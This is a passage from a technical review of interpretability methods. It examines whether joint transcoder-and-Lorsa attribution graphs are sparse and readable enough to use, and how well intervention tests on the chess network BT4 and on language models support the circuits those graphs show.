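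These improvements are too slow to easily offset the extra error from replacing attention. In the illustration with independent errors, replacing attention made the final error 1.45 times as long. To cancel this, each module's own error would have to be 1.45 times shorter, which means a squared error 2.1 times smaller. If the same relationship held far outside the tested range, this would take about 100 times as many features per layer. The tests covered only MLPs and only a fourfold increase, from 8,192 to 32,768 features, so the calculation mainly shows that offsetting the error through size alone would take far more features. Lorsa may improve at a different rate, and many of its units can be dead after training, which would waste part of any increase.

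A cheaper way to reduce the transcoders' own error is to add a skip connection, a linear map from the module's input straight to its output:

y = W_D z + W_S x + b_D

*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) compares these skip transcoders with ordinary transcoders and SAEs at three sizes, from 32,768 to 131,072 features. At every size, inserting the skip transcoder raised the model's loss the least.

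The skip connection keeps every arrow in a graph linear, but it creates routes that pass through W_S without going through any feature. The arrows would then combine many of these routes, much as arrows in transcoder-only graphs combine many chains of attention heads. Some of the computation would move from the error nodes into the arrows, where it is no easier to interpret. A similar map for Lorsa would help less, because a linear map at one position can't bring in information from other positions.

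## Whether the graphs are sparse enough to read

Letting more units be active reduces a replacement's error, but each active unit adds a node to the graph. Researchers have to prune a joint graph before they can read it, and then work out what the remaining units mean.

### Counting nodes, arrows and query-key pairs

In Lin and colleagues' chess network, 57,600 units are active on each board, or 900 per square (15 layers × 2 modules × 30 units). The total is the same for a bare endgame and a crowded middlegame, because TopK always keeps 30 units per module on each square.

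Qwen3-1.7B has more active units per position. Its 28 Lorsa modules each keep 64, or 1,792 per token. The release pages don't state how many transcoder features are active, but Neuronpedia's page for the layer 24 Lorsa module lists a file path where that layer's transcoder folder is inside a folder named "k64". If the transcoders also keep 64, a 16-token prompt has about 57,000 active units, roughly as many as a chessboard.

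| Before pruning | LC0 BT4 | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Lorsa units per position | 450 | 1,792 |
| Transcoder features per position | 450 | 1,792 (if 64 per layer) |
| Both together, per position | 900 | 3,584 |
| Positions | 64 squares | 16 tokens |
| Active units in the whole graph | 57,600 | 57,344 |
| Query-key pairs behind one attention score in the last layer | 705,600 | 11.9 million |

The TopK cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) in *Cross-Layer TopK* have 289 to 360 active features per token on the larger Qwen3-8B. The joint model has about ten times as many nodes per token. The difference is partly due to the choice of settings, since those CLTs average ten or fewer features per layer and have a larger error as a result.

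Adding Lorsa units to a graph creates fewer possible arrows than the increase in nodes suggests. In a transcoder-only graph, a feature can have arrows from every feature in the layers below, because the frozen heads can bring it information from any square. In a joint graph, only Lorsa units can have arrows from other squares, and a transcoder feature has arrows only from its own square. A linear transcoder-only graph of the chess network would have 28,800 features and about 387 million possible arrows. Adding Lorsa doubles the nodes, which would normally roughly quadruple the possible arrows, but the joint graph has only about 787 million, 98% of which lead into Lorsa units.

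The explanations of attention can be far larger. A Lorsa unit in the chess network's last layer scores one square against another, and 14 × 2 × 30 = 840 earlier units have written to each square, so the score expands into 840 × 840 = 705,600 pairs of units. The unit attends across all 64 squares, so its full attention pattern on one square involves about 45 million pairs. The policy head scores each move by reading the residual stream at the source and target squares after all 15 layers, so the count for a single move could reach 900 × 900 = 810,000 pairs.

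Listing marginal contributors, as Neuronpedia does for Qwen3-1.7B, would reduce 705,600 numbers to 840 + 840 = 1,680. Most pairs probably contribute almost nothing. Kamath and colleagues could describe the heads in the "Aunt Sally" example with a few kinds of pair. But neither Lin and colleagues nor Neuronpedia's release page reports how many pairs account for most of a Lorsa unit's score, which determines whether a person can read the explanation.

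### What an attention node replaces

The extra nodes save a reader some work. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Florent Draye, Anson Lei and colleagues use transcoder-only graphs to study the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is". A cluster of features for "large" connects directly to the logit for "small". In ordinary GPT-2, more than 40 attention heads carry 80% of that connection, and the graph shows none of them. To find them, the researchers blocked one head at a time and recomputed each arrow without it, which took several hours per graph.

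In a joint graph, the units that carry "large" to the last position would already be nodes with their own labels. How much easier this makes the graph to read depends on how many units carry the same information. In the chess network, the three Lorsa units that carry information about one bishop write in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities between 0.82 and 0.97, compared with 0.17 for random pairs. Three nodes are much easier to read than 40 heads, but a reader still sees the same fact three times. Neither team traced the same connection with both kinds of graph, so the average improvement is unknown.

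### How pruning works

Pruning removes the nodes and arrows that matter least to the output. Hanna and Ameisen rank them by total influence, as Ameisen and colleagues did. If M is the matrix of arrow weights, scaled in the same way as for the replacement score, the total influence of every node on every other is

M + M² + M³ + …

The first term counts direct arrows, the second counts paths of two arrows, and so on. The sum ends because arrows only lead to later layers.

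Suppose 60% of a logit's input comes from feature A and 40% from feature B, and feature C supplies half of A's input and a quarter of B's. C has no arrow to the logit, but it still has an influence of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.4 on the logit. An arrow's influence is its scaled weight times the influence of the node it leads to, so the arrow from C to B has an influence of 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. Researchers keep the most influential nodes and arrows and delete the rest.

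Hanna and Ameisen's limit of 7,500 features per graph would be much more restrictive for a joint graph. On a chessboard or a 16-token Qwen3-1.7B prompt, it would leave out 87% of the active units from the start.

Lin and colleagues prune by steering instead. They keep the 200 features whose removal changes the move's probability most (0.35% of the active units, about three per square). They keep an arrow between two features only if steering the earlier one changes the later one's activation by more than 10%. Unlike ranking by frozen arrows, pruning by steering can keep a feature that affects the move only by directing attention.

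The ranking doesn't seem to depend much on the steering strength. They varied the steering factor from −2 to 2 for ten random features in each of 100 positions, and the effect on the move's probability was close to linear, with an average correlation of 0.96. But they changed one feature at a time, so this test doesn't show that the effects of several features add up.

### What a pruned graph leaves out

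Pruning loses the most when the model spreads a behaviour over several units. Suppose three similar Lorsa units each have an influence of 4%, and the cutoff is 5%. Pruning deletes all three, although a single unit doing the same work would have an influence of 12% and survive. Steering has the same weakness, because Lin and colleagues found that removing any one of a group of similar features in different layers had only a weak effect on the output. Joint graphs tend to contain such groups because each sparse unit covers only one layer.

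The 10% rule for arrows has a similar effect. If twenty features each change a later one by 5%, the later feature appears in the graph with no causes.

Keeping a fixed number of features also makes it hard to judge how complete a graph is. Every graph has 200 nodes, whether the move is simple or complicated, and Lin and colleagues don't report how much of a move's probability depends on those nodes. They also focus on moves the network gives a probability above 25%, because the effects on less likely moves are noisier. Their graphs are therefore better suited to explaining why the network gives a move a high probability than why it gives a good move a low one.

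Each graph also covers a single output. Lin and colleagues compared the 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves and found an average overlap of 7%, or about 13 shared features. (Overlap is the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either set.) When the network strongly preferred one move, the overlap was 1.6%, or about three features. Random sets would overlap by 0.17%. To learn how the network chose between three plausible moves, a reader has to read three largely separate graphs.

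### Grouping features into supernodes

Even 200 nodes are hard to take in at once, so researchers merge features with related meanings into supernodes. In the graph for "The opposite of 'large' is", Draye and colleagues sort everything into four groups that a reader can follow easily: features for "opposite", features for "large", features active on bracketed tokens, and the logit for "small".

The three bishop units would make a well-supported supernode because their output directions are so similar. Other groupings depend more on judgement about what the features mean. Grouping is also riskier for attention units than for transcoder features. Two Lorsa units can carry the same information but attend for different reasons, and merging them into a supernode hides this difference, which the joint graph was meant to show.

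Grouping takes a lot of work too. Someone has to look at the inputs that activate each feature, and 200 features for each of three moves can mean several hundred labels for one chess position. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering method that reduces the work of labelling supernodes by hand. For chess, Lin and colleagues report that language models still struggle to label features reliably, even when given the board, the active squares and the z-pattern. They add that many features are easier to interpret inside a graph than alone, so labelling features one by one may make a graph seem less readable than it is.

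### The size of published joint graphs

The only firm figure for a full-size model is Lin and colleagues' 200 features per move. They chose this number as a setting, so it doesn't show that 200 features are enough. A graph with 200 nodes can have at most 19,900 arrows, and the paper doesn't report how many remain after pruning.

The chess graphs do become simpler towards the output, and in the late layers a reader can ignore most of the board. Across 1,000 random positions, the influence of the selected features became more concentrated on the move's source and target squares with depth, and by the last layer nearly all of it was on those squares. Lin and colleagues connect this to the policy head, which reads only those two squares.

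The blog post by Johnny Lin and colleagues shows a CRM graph for Qwen3-1.7B on a prompt about Dallas and Austin, but neither the post nor the release page gives node or arrow counts. Anyone can generate a graph and count them, but the counts depend on the prompt and the pruning settings.

### Whether the units have readable meanings

Even a small graph is useless if its nodes are meaningless. The most direct evidence comes from the three chess players who rated transcoder features and MLP neurons for Lin and colleagues. Their Elo ratings were above 2100, 2000 and 1000. They also rated Lorsa units, working independently and scoring both how consistent each pattern was and how complex it seemed.

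| Average score (1–5) | Consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder features | 4.15 | 2.25 |
| Lorsa units | 3.73 | 2.54 |
| MLP neurons | 2.05 | 1.45 |

The Lorsa consistency score is probably too low because Lin and colleagues hid the z-patterns to keep the comparison blind. The raters saw which squares a unit was active on but not where its information came from. A unit that marks the squares a knight can reach is easy to recognise when the display also points to the knight, but the raters had to guess that connection.

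Lin and colleagues report only average ratings, not the number of units rated or how much the players agreed. One of the players is far weaker than the network and may not recognise advanced tactics. Lin and colleagues also left the original attention heads out of the comparison, because a Lorsa activation combines queries, keys and values, while a head's attention pattern reflects only queries and keys. So the ratings can't establish that Lorsa units are easier to read than the heads they replace. The players also didn't rate the lists of query and key features that explain a unit's attention.

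Lin and colleagues also checked 21 features against hand-written rules, such as "active on squares that our own knight can reach". They measured precision (how often the rule holds when the feature is active) and recall (how often the feature is active when the rule holds). The nine Lorsa units had precisions from 83.5% to 100%, while the five transcoder features for tactics and queen exchanges were all below 75%. Recall varied much more. The knight unit was active on 61% of the squares that fit its rule, but a unit for squares that an enemy rook defends along its row was active on only 24% of them. Low recall suggests the unit's meaning is narrower than its label. The researchers chose these features as examples of interpretable ones, so the figures don't show what share of a typical graph a reader could label. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that some features remain hard to interpret, including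 some that are active on many inputs.

Neuron graphs can be small despite the neurons' low score. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are" to agree with the subject. They kept the most important MLP neurons and set the rest to their average activations. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb, which made the neuron circuits as small as circuits built from sparse autoencoder features. They found smaller circuits than earlier work by using the activations inside the MLP instead of its output, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and by using a better method for ranking neurons.

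This is good evidence that researchers don't need a trained replacement to get a small MLP graph, at least for a simple grammatical task. But Arora and colleagues hold attention patterns constant when they calculate importance, so their circuits don't explain attention.

### Training the model to attend sparsely

Draye and colleagues make attention sparse by adding a gate to every attention weight and continuing to train the model. The gate G_ij is either 0 or 1, and the probability that it is 1 depends on the query and key:

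out_i = Σ_j G_ij A_ij v_j

G_ij = 1 with probability σ(q_i · k_j)

Here v_j is the value vector at position j, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's prediction loss below a target. The penalty on open gates increases when the loss is below the target and decreases when the loss is above it.

On GPT-2, this left 0.22% of the attention connections open and raised the loss from 3.48 to about 3.50. On OLMo-7B, a larger open model, it left 0.44% open and raised the loss from 2.25 to about 2.29. The researchers then trained CLTs on the ordinary and the sparse GPT-2 and compared ten pruned attribution graphs from each. To account for 90% of the attribution behind an arrow, the sparse model needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs (each pair is one head reading from one position and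 writing to another). Working out which heads carried each arrow took minutes instead of hours. In the "opposite of 'large'" example, five heads carried most of the connection, down from more than 40, and all five read from "large" and wrote to the last position. That reduction is well above the average.

The drawback is that the graph explains the sparse model rather than the original. When GPT-2 had to copy a sequence of letters, 61 heads accounted for 90% of its preference for the right answer, compared with nine in the sparse version. The two models have nearly the same loss but don't copy in the same way, so a circuit found in one may be missing from the other. A head in the sparse model can also still have several roles, because the training penalises the number of connections, not the number of roles.

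The evidence on attribution graphs is also narrow. It covers only GPT-2, because the researchers found it too expensive to train CLTs on OLMo-7B. They trained the sparse GPT-2 on sequences of just 64 tokens.

### Training with sparse weights from the start

OpenAI researchers have trained transformers in which most of the weights are zero. This could make attention easier to explain because a query or key matrix with few nonzero entries reads from only a few dimensions of the residual stream. An attention score would then be a sum over a few pairs of dimensions instead of hundreds of thousands of pairs of features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, lists weight-sparse and attention-sparse training among methods for building models that are interpretable by design.

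The approach gives up the existing model, so it can't explain why Qwen3 or GPT-2 produced a particular answer. In a post, Johnny Lin and colleagues announce a viewer for one of OpenAI's sparse models, which was trained only on Python code. The viewer covers the MLPs but not attention, and they warn that the work is not fully validated. Sparse weights don't guarantee simple nodes. Both positive and negative activations carry meaning in this model, so a node can need two labels. One neuron is strongly positive on the keyword "for" and strongly negative on the built-in function "sorted".

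### Tracing attention without a replacement

ACC++, Franco and colleagues' method for tracing why a head attended to a token, produces small graphs. They average 8 nodes and 7 arrows when Gemma-2 2B has to predict a gendered pronoun, and 45 nodes and 81 arrows when GPT-2 Small has to name a year later than one in the prompt. The method also needs no training and only one forward pass per prompt, which makes it practical to compare circuits across many prompts.

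These sizes aren't directly comparable with those of a joint graph because each node is a whole attention head, a whole MLP layer or a token embedding. The labels are on the arrows, and each arrow is a signal that one component writes and a later head uses to determine where it attends. If a signal comes from an MLP, the graph doesn't show how the MLP computed it.

Many of the arrows also lack a usable label. In Gemma-2 2B, 31% of signals passed the researchers' interpretability test, so a reader could expect labels for about 67 of the 215 arrows in the model's average graph for identifying an indirect object. The test is lenient, since a label only has to fit the texts that activate the signal better than it fits random texts.

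ACC++ has the opposite gap from a transcoder-only graph. Its arrows show why a head attended to a token, but they don't trace the information the head moved from it. On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, ACC++ could show which signals made a head attend to "Sally", but a reader would have to find out separately what the head copied.

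## What intervention tests have shown in chess and language models

A circuit graph small enough to read can still describe the wrong computation. Its nodes and edges come from the replacement model, which may compute the original model's output in a different way. Suppose a language model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas by first representing Texas, while its replacement has learned to go directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". Both give the right answer, and the difference appears only when a researcher suppresses the Texas features, which changes the original model's answer but not the replacement's.

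Ameisen and colleagues use the term mechanistic faithfulness for how closely two models agree under changes like this. Low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee it, because a transcoder could match every output in its training data and still compute a different function, with the difference showing only on unfamiliar inputs. They therefore treat attribution graphs as hypotheses and test them with interventions, changing an activation inside the original model and measuring the effect on later features and the output.

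### Kinds of intervention

The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a unit's output. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graph and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graph had assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72 (1 would be an exact match), so the graphs were a fairly good guide to which features affect which others. They were worse at predicting the size of the effects. One layer after a change, the local replacement model's response had a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The errors in size grew over later layers, and grew more with larger transcoders.

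Some of this agreement is automatic because Ameisen and colleagues kept the attention patterns constant during these tests. An arrow from feature A to feature B is then a fixed product of weights, so suppressing A has to lower B by roughly the predicted amount. The tests become informative one step later, when the change in B should affect feature C or the predicted word.

Their addition example is an informative test. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "36+59=" with 95, and the graph has separate pathways for the last digit and for the approximate size of the sum. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as it would if it added 9 to itself for the last digit and kept the tens digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly showed that the two pathways are separate,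 but it didn't predict exactly how the model would fail.

Holding attention patterns constant during interventions is a poor fit for a joint graph, because the query and key features the graph lists are supposed to be the ones that would change the pattern. Sparse attention units also allow two more specific interventions. Masking sets one entry of a unit's attention pattern to zero, removing its input from one position and leaving the rest intact, to test whether that source matters. Copying takes a unit's activation at one position and inserts it at another where the unit was inactive, to test how later layers use its output. Lin and colleagues used both on the chess network BT4, along with ablation and steering.

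### A checkmate that the chess network undervalues

Their main case is a position in which White can give checkmate in one move by capturing the pawn on h7 with the queen (Qxh7+). Black's king can't capture the queen because White's bishop on d3 protects it along a diagonal. Black's rook on f7 can't capture it because Black's own knight on g7 blocks the row.

BT4 gives Qxh7+ a probability of only 28.8%. It gives 35.8% to fxg7+, a pawn capture, and 26.1% to Qxd7, another capture by the queen. BT4 solves almost every mate-in-one puzzle, so this failure is unusual and may be better evidence about its rare mistakes than about its ordinary play.

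The graph for Qxh7+ contains the three similar Lorsa units that carry information about the bishop from d3 to h7. Lin and colleagues masked all three units' attention from h7 to d3. The units' activations fell sharply, and the probability of Qxh7+ fell from 28.75% to 23.35%.

This is good evidence that the information these units read from d3 contributes to the move. The network doesn't depend heavily on them, though, since the move kept about four fifths of its probability. Lin and colleagues attribute the small effect to overlap between units in different layers, which they call cross-layer superposition. But the mask covered all three at once, so any remaining copies of the information must be elsewhere, perhaps in units the researchers didn't identify or in the part of the attention output that Lorsa fails to reconstruct.

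Lin and colleagues then steered the three units at a strength of −2, and the probability of Qxh7+ fell to 0.7%. Ablation (−1) removes each unit's output, but a strength of −2 replaces it with its opposite, so the residual stream at h7 receives a signal against the bishop's control of the square. Suppose the total bishop signal at h7 is 10 and the three units supply 4 of it. Removing their output leaves 6, while reversing it leaves 2. Reversal can therefore also cancel bishop signal from elsewhere in the model.

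That accounts for some of the gap between the two results, but probably not all of it. On the scale of log-odds, which doesn't flatten out near zero as probability does, steering had about 14 times the effect of masking. If the effect were proportional to the change in the units' output, steering at −2 would have twice the effect of removing the output entirely. To reach 14 times, masking would have to have removed only about a seventh of the units' output, which doesn't fit a sharp fall in their activations. Several explanations are possible:

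- Later layers may compensate for a small loss of the bishop signal but not for its reversal.
- The layers that decide whether h7 is safe for the queen may respond abruptly once the signal drops below some level.
- A reversed signal may be so unlike anything in the network's training that it disrupts the computation in other ways.

Lin and colleagues' tests can't distinguish between these, because they changed only one feature at a time when they checked steering strength. It would help to steer the three units together at several strengths between 0 and −2, and to steer three unrelated units at −2 as a control, but the paper reports neither test.

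Ameisen and colleagues also needed strong steering in language models, often pushing features to negative multiples of their activation before a prediction changed. In one prompt, suppressing a feature for "say a word with A as its second letter" had little effect at −1 and a clear effect at −5. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. The 0.7% result is best read in the same way. It shows that the direction these units write in matters a great deal for Qxh7+, but not how much of the network's own decision passed through the units.

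Another Lorsa unit, in layer 0, is active on squares that an enemy rook defends along its row. In this position it is active on g7, where the knight stands, and inactive on h7. Lin and colleagues copied its activation from g7 to h7, which should make later layers compute as if the rook defended h7. The probability of Qxh7+ fell to 9.32%.

The changes in later features make this result more convincing than the probability alone would. A unit for "an enemy knight blocks the rook's protection", a unit for queen checks supported along a diagonal, and a layer 8 transcoder feature that marks queen targets all lost their entire activation on h7. In layer 13, though, a feature for squares where the queen can give checkmate lost only 31.5%. Either some information about the mate reached layer 13 by other routes, or later layers partly corrected the false signal. Some of the 100% losses may overstate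 the change because of the TopK cutoff.

Copying shows that a signal for "the rook defends h7" is enough to steer the network away from the move. It doesn't show that the network normally considers the move because the unit is inactive on h7. The unit has low recall, so its inactivity on a square is weak evidence that no rook defends that square. Other units must supply the rest of the information about rooks.

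The largest effect came from White's pawn on g2, which has no part in the checkmate. When Lin and colleagues took the pawn off the board, BT4 gave Qxh7+ a probability of 91.7%. They got almost the same result when they left the pawn in place and ablated one transcoder feature on g2, a layer 0 feature that is active on White's pawns.

| Move | Original position | Pawn removed from the board | Pawn feature ablated |
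|---|---|---|---|
| Qxh7+ (checkmate) | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| fxg7+ | 35.8% | 0.26% | 1.20% |
| Qxd7 | 26.1% | 0.61% | 0.28% |

This is the best-supported result in the case, because the researchers could compare the intervention with a real change to the input. Ablating the feature has nearly the same effect as removing the pawn, so the feature carries most of the information the network uses about that pawn. But a layer 0 pawn feature is very close to the input, so the match provides little evidence about the reasoning in the next 14 layers.

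Lin and colleagues go on to explain why the pawn matters. They argue that BT4 gives too much weight to defence, and that the pawn makes White's position look stable enough for the network to overlook an immediate win. They call this "defensive fixation" and support it with two further links:

- Ablating the pawn feature lowered a queen-exchange feature on h3, where White's queen stands, by 37%. This feature tends to be more active when the queen has a defender, with a correlation of 0.52. Steering it at −2 raised the probability of Qxh7+ by 3.62% and of Qxd7 by 2.03%.
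- A Lorsa unit for threatened checks by an enemy rook or queen moved from g2 to g7 after the ablation. Copying its g2 activation to g7 on the original board lowered fxg7+ from 35.78% to 32.58%.

These results support a causal chain less strongly than Lin and colleagues claim. Ablating the pawn feature raised the probability of Qxh7+ by 62 percentage points, but steering the queen-exchange feature raised it by less than 4. The steering also raised Qxd7, which almost disappeared when they ablated the pawn feature. The copied threat signal lowered fxg7+ by 3 points, compared with almost 35 points after the ablation. Both links seem to be real, but most of the pawn feature's effect must come through other paths.

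The shift could also have a simpler explanation. The pawn defends the queen on h3 and shields White's king, so without it any move that doesn't end the game at once is riskier, and a good player would rate fxg7+ lower too. The scores that BT4 computes before converting them to probabilities fit this explanation. After the ablation, the score for Qxh7+ rose by 1.5, while fxg7+ fell by 3.1 and Qxd7 by 4.2. If the other scores had stayed the same, the probability of Qxh7+ would have risen to only about 64%. Much of the change came from the alternatives getting worse, which could happen even if the network had not been too cautious.

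Lin and colleagues include graphs for several other positions but did not run the same masking and copying tests on them. In one, BT4 sacrifices a knight on g6 to set up a mate on the next move, and the graph contains features for the rook's follow-up attack from h4. A Lorsa unit in layer 14 carries that information back to g6. This agrees with earlier evidence that chess transformers look ahead, but Lin and colleagues did not test whether BT4 needs this unit to find the sacrifice.

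### Do rival moves use separate pathways?

The case suggested that BT4 uses mostly different features to evaluate each candidate move, and the low overlap between the features for its top two moves supports this. Lin and colleagues also sorted the positions by the gap between the two moves' probabilities.

| Positions | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| All | 7.05% |
| Confident (gap of at least 80 points) | 1.63% |
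| Confused (gap of at most 20 points) | 8.39% |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% |
| Random sets of features | 0.17% |

The overlap is highest when the two moves involve the same piece. Lin and colleagues conclude that BT4 reasons about candidate moves in parallel.

Two details of the method affect these figures in opposite directions. Lin and colleagues measure a feature's influence by the change in a move's probability, and probabilities must add up to one. If two moves each have a 45% probability and an ablation cuts the first to 20%, the second rises to about 65% even if the feature has nothing to do with it. The feature can then count as influential for both moves, which inflates the overlap in close positions. In the confident positions, the second move has a probability of at most 10%, and measured effects are noisy at such low probabilities. That noise would reduce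 the overlap between the two moves' lists of features.

They also measured how strongly the features affect one another. Path cohesion is the average relative change in a later feature when they ablate an earlier feature from the same move's pathway. Path coupling is the same average when the two features come from different moves' pathways. In confident positions, cohesion was 67.1% and coupling was 1.8%, and cohesion was higher than coupling in every group.

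A gap this large is hard to attribute to noise, but it may partly reflect the layout of the board. Late in the network, each move's influential features are mostly on its own two squares, and features on the same square can affect each other directly through the residual stream. Features for different moves are often on different squares, where they can interact only through attention. Cohesion would therefore tend to exceed coupling even if the pathways had no special structure. Comparing pairs of features on the same squares, some within one pathway and some not, would show how much of the gap the layout doesn't explain.

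### The Dallas–Austin graph

For language models, the published evidence from joint graphs is mostly the graphs themselves. The example in the announcement by Johnny Lin and colleagues is the Dallas–Austin prompt, which Anthropic researchers had made a standard example of circuit tracing. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. OpenMOSS's Complete Replacement Model produced the announcement's graph of this prompt for Qwen3-1.7B.

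In a transcoder-only graph of this prompt, arrows run directly from features on "Dallas" to features at the last position. The joint graph puts Lorsa units between them, with their z-patterns and QK tracing results. If one unit moves "Texas" to the last position and another moves "Dallas", the joint graph can show whether the model got from Dallas to Texas before or after moving the information. This is less clear in the transcoder-only graph, which doesn't show the attention heads its arrows pass through.

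However, the prompt is an easy test of attention tracing because it names only one city, which leaves little to explain about why the model attends to "Dallas". A prompt that mentions two cities and asks about one of them would be a better test, since the query and key features would have to explain why the model read from the right one. Researchers could then suppress the top key feature in Qwen3-1.7B, let the attention patterns change, and see whether the model switches to the capital of the other city's state.

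Neither the announcement nor Neuronpedia's release page reports an intervention on this graph. Limited tools may be part of the reason. The PyPI documentation for circuit-tracer, an open-source library for building attribution graphs, describes a "Steer" button on Neuronpedia for one model, Gemma-2 2B (*Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*). OpenMOSS may have reported tests in its own write-up.

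Researchers have changed a language model's answer by steering small groups of MLP neurons that encode the step from a city to its state. This is evidence that the model answers in two steps, but it concerns MLPs, not attention. The strongest evidence about attention in language models is still the "Aunt Sally" experiment by Kamath and colleagues. They intervened on Claude 3.5 Haiku's original heads, so their results support the general idea of tracing attention to pairs of features but don't test Lorsa units. An experiment by He and colleagues removed features from the input of a Lorsa unit and recomputed its attention, but that only tests what the replacement would do.

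### Checking a graph against a known mechanism

Interventions test one claim at a time. Researchers can also trace a behaviour they already understand and see whether the graph recovers the known mechanism. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, does this for cross-layer transcoders. It uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which GPT-2 Small should complete with a later year. Michael Hanna and two co-authors had partly reverse-engineered this behaviour in 2023, finding MLP neurons that raise the scores of years after the starting year and lower the scores of earlier ones.

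Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on GPT-2 Small and built an attribution graph for the 1711 prompt. They took the 16 features with the strongest connections to each of the ten most likely completions. For each feature, they ran about 100 versions of the prompt with different starting years and calculated how much the feature raised or lowered the score of every possible end year. Hanna and colleagues had charted the same effects for neurons, so the two sets of results could be compared directly.

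The match was partial. Many of the most influential features favoured later years, and on ordinary text they tended to activate just before the larger numbers in a sequence. But some depended little on the starting year. One of the strongest, in layer 8, favoured end years above 60 almost regardless of the start, so it would promote 1762 as the end of a war that began in 1790. Another contributed only when the starting year was 1711, which is more like a stored answer than a comparison. A third favoured small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Goodfire also found a feature that favoured even end years after odd starting years and was active on phrases such as "pros and cons".

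These differences have several possible causes. The transcoder may split one comparison into many narrow cases that the original neurons handle together, which would make the graph unfaithful even if its predictions were accurate. Goodfire also selected features using a single prompt, whereas Hanna and colleagues combined results from many, so some of the odd features may be specific to 1711. The charts also show each feature alone, although the model adds their effects together. Goodfire didn't run interventions, which could have shown whether GPT-2 Small depends on the narrow features.

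Even so, the comparison revealed problems that a reader of the graph alone would probably have missed. The layer 8 feature doesn't compare the two years, but only the chart across starting years shows this. The texts that activate it most make it look like a clean "later year" feature.

Goodfire's task depends mainly on MLPs, and the original attention layers stayed in place. A similar test of a joint model needs a behaviour whose known mechanism runs through attention. He et al. recovered induction in a two-layer transformer, but a harder candidate is identifying the indirect object of a sentence in GPT-2 Small. Researchers have already worked out which heads take part in this task and which names they attend to. An experiment could train Lorsa units and transcoders on GPT-2 Small, check whether the query and key features match those roles, and measure whether suppressing the features moves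 the original heads' attention from one name to the other. This would test what a joint graph adds to a transcoder-only one.
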